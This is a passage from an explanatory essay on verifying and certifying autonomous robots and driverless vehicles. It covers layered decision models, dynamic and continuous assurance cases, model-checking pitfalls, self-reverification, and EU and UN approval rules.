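|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Immediate responses to the surroundings | Autopilot | Theorem proving, tests, runtime monitors |
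| Rules | Required behaviour in normal situations | Rules of the air | Model checking, theorem proving, automatic code analysis, tests, monitors |
| Principles | Unexpected situations, including when to break a rule | Airmanship | Model checking of explicit reasoning, monitors that can veto an action |

Model checking suits the reactions layer less well because speeds and forces vary continuously. The principles layer has the least evidence. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it, and theorem proving was rarely used there. A simple robot may hardly need this layer. They regard the principles layer of a robot vacuum cleaner as trivial, because switching off is an adequate response to almost any problem.

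If a worker collapses inside a forbidden zone of the waste store, the robot could enter the zone to check on them. An absolute ban on entry belongs to the rules layer, and a decision to override it belongs to the principles layer. If the company wants the robot to make such decisions, the main claim has to allow for them, and the proof that routes avoid forbidden zones no longer covers every case.

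Fisher and colleagues work out what a certifier should check by starting with the licences that people need for the same work. A written exam can test a pilot's knowledge, but software could store the answers without being able to apply them, so they recommend testing it in scenarios that require the knowledge. Licensing bodies also take many human abilities for granted. A pilot would notice if a wing came off, whereas software needs an explicit requirement to treat this as a fault. Regulators should also state how much useful work they expect, since an air traffic system could prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft.

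Fisher and colleagues also criticise existing certification for often assuming a finite, fixed list of hazards that engineers can identify in advance. Their layers help organise evidence about known decisions but do not identify hazards missing from the list. The layers, like Fisher's separate decision-making component, are also hard to apply to a single network that turns images into steering commands.

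### Keeping the argument up to date

*Assured Autonomy* emphasises that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. Yet traditional assurance cases are static, because developers write them before the system enters service and do not expect to change them often. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) note in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that, on this view, an argument that needs updating after operation begins was invalid from the start.

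In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Asaadi, Denney and colleagues (2020) propose assurance cases that can change during operation, along with a system architecture to support them. They designed the approach for autonomous systems with machine-learning components.

In the waste store, a dynamic case might connect the claim that navigation is safe to a runtime monitor that measures how far the robot strays. Suppose the robot strays more than half a metre on 3 of its first 40 winter patrols. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of three or more such errors in 40 patrols would be less than 1 per cent. The system would then reopen the claim, which a static case would leave unchanged, and restrict the robot to the wider aisles until engineers had found the cause.

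Updating the case is also risky if engineers can lower the target whenever the robot misses it, because they could then keep the case up to date without ever having to stop the robot. They need to decide in advance which results would end the permission to operate.

### An argument that follows the model checker

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) define continuous assurance as a process that covers design, operation and later changes. So far they have built only the design stage. Their example is also a robot that inspects a nuclear store. It visits four waypoints, slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and halts when radiation becomes critical. A "safety wrapper" enforces these responses and blocks commands that would override them.

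The team modelled the robot in RoboChart, a language for robot control software, and examined its logic with the model checker FDR4. For example, they showed that a 209-state model of the wrapper could never get stuck. They also modelled the robot in PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate the chances of events such as finishing the route or entering a forbidden zone.

The PRISM2GSN plugin turns the PRISM results into part of an assurance case. When an engineer saves the properties file, the plugin runs PRISM, reads the results and rebuilds the argument. The main claim is that the robot satisfies the listed properties, and each property has its own claim, with the formula and result attached.

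Much of the work is still manual. Engineers have to link the RoboChart results themselves and add the labels that will eventually connect claims to monitors. Under the plan, a claim would reopen when its confidence score drops below a threshold, such as 0.95, and labels for the cost of new evidence would help engineers decide what to recheck first. An engineer who changes the PRISM model also has to save the property file before the argument updates.

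Automation keeps the argument consistent with the formula but does not check whether the formula expresses the claim. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as guaranteeing that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its slower mode. The formula requires only that, with probability 1, the robot is in that mode during a warning at some point. A robot that failed to slow down for nine warnings and slowed down for the tenth would satisfy it. The formula is also violated when a robot meets no warning, even if it would have responded correctly. Most patrols in the published model meet no warning, so the formula is false there whether or not the wrapper works.

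The model has another problem that an automatic update would pass on. PRISM chooses at random between the actions available in this kind of model, and after a critical reading, driving on is as likely as halting. A patrol has four moves, each with a 1 per cent chance of entering a forbidden zone. Each of the three intermediate stops has a 2 per cent chance of a critical reading. If the robot always halted after one, its chance of finishing would be

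0.99⁴ × 0.98³ ≈ 0.904

In the published model it halts only half the time, so the chance is

0.99⁴ × 0.99³ ≈ 0.932

The extra three percentage points come from patrols in which the robot kept driving through critical radiation. In the regenerated argument, the higher figure would count as evidence of success. A comparison with the RoboChart model could reveal the mistake, because in that model the wrapper has to respond to each reading with the right speed command. This is a good reason to automate the link between the two sets of results as well.

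### Who verifies the verifier?

Leahy and colleagues go further and imagine a "self-reverifying" system, which would run new simulations or tests to check whether it is still fit for its task. They add that someone would have to verify the re-verifier. If another program does this, that program needs verifying too, and so on.

The regress can stop at a program that does not change. Engineers can verify a model checker before the robot enters service, and the robot can then use it to check new models. The fixed program can be small, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A complicated, untrusted program can search for the proof, as long as a simple, verified one checks every step.

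The fixed checker can confirm that the reasoning is correct, but not that the new model describes the world. Suppose the robot slips on a wet floor and concludes that a wheel is worn. It could update its model of the wheel, prove that it is safe at a lower speed, and still slide into a forbidden zone. The checker would find no mistake in the proof. Only evidence from outside the model, such as a look at the floor, could correct the diagnosis.

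A cautious arrangement would let the robot use its own verification only to restrict itself. If the re-verifier made a mistake, the robot would still have no more permissions than people had already granted. A person would have to approve any wider use, such as a new room or a higher speed. This works for a robot that can safely stop where it is, but it is less reassuring for a car in traffic.

### What regulators require

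In the European Union, fully driverless vehicles need approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Manufacturers must show that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. They submit a safety concept and describe their verification methods and the normal, critical and failure scenarios they selected. Authorities assess the results, including those from simulation, and manufacturers must report data from vehicles in use.

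Since 2022, a small-series scheme has limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres per hour. It adds driving tests, with pass criteria set by the approval authority. In one test, the car must stop for the "smallest relevant object" on ramps and behind curves. The manufacturer specifies that object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. A toddler sitting on the ground could therefore fall outside the test, unless the authority challenges the manufacturer's choice or adds a scenario.

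The United Nations adopted global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that they take effect in January 2027, although WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they would take effect in about a month. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules require a safety case made of claims, arguments and evidence, and the responsible authority or a designated assessor reviews it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks.

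The UN rules compare the system with a "competent and careful human driver". This seems stricter than the EU's comparison with manual driving, which includes drunk and distracted driving. Waymo's crash figures use the average human driver as a benchmark, so they are more relevant to the EU definition than to the UN one.

The legal force of the UN rules depends on the country. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that one version binds countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and the members of the EU. The other is a technical standard that countries such as the United States, Canada and China can choose to adopt. The *Notice and Request for Comment* from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, asked for views on the draft and how it might relate to future domestic rules. China has its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs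 says will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers high-risk AI, but its main duties for such systems were postponed in 2026. They will begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Developers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and test their systems against measures and thresholds set in advance. Driverless vehicles are largely exempt from these duties because vehicle law covers them.

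The UN framework and the AI Act treat learning after approval differently. According to Mondaq, the UN framework bans self-modifying AI, which avoids much of the problem of systems re-verifying themselves. The AI Act lets a high-risk system keep learning without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. This is close to a dynamic assurance case with fixed limits.

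Formal proof has no special status in these rules. Manufacturers describe their methods and tools on the EU's application form for driverless vehicles, and they can include a proof but don't have to. Mondaq and WAM list simulation, track tests and road trials as the evidence required under the UN rules, though a proof could still support a claim in the safety case. The AI Act requires testing and does not mention formal proof. A manufacturer that has proved its planner correct can therefore use the proof to strengthen its argument, but it still has to do the tests.
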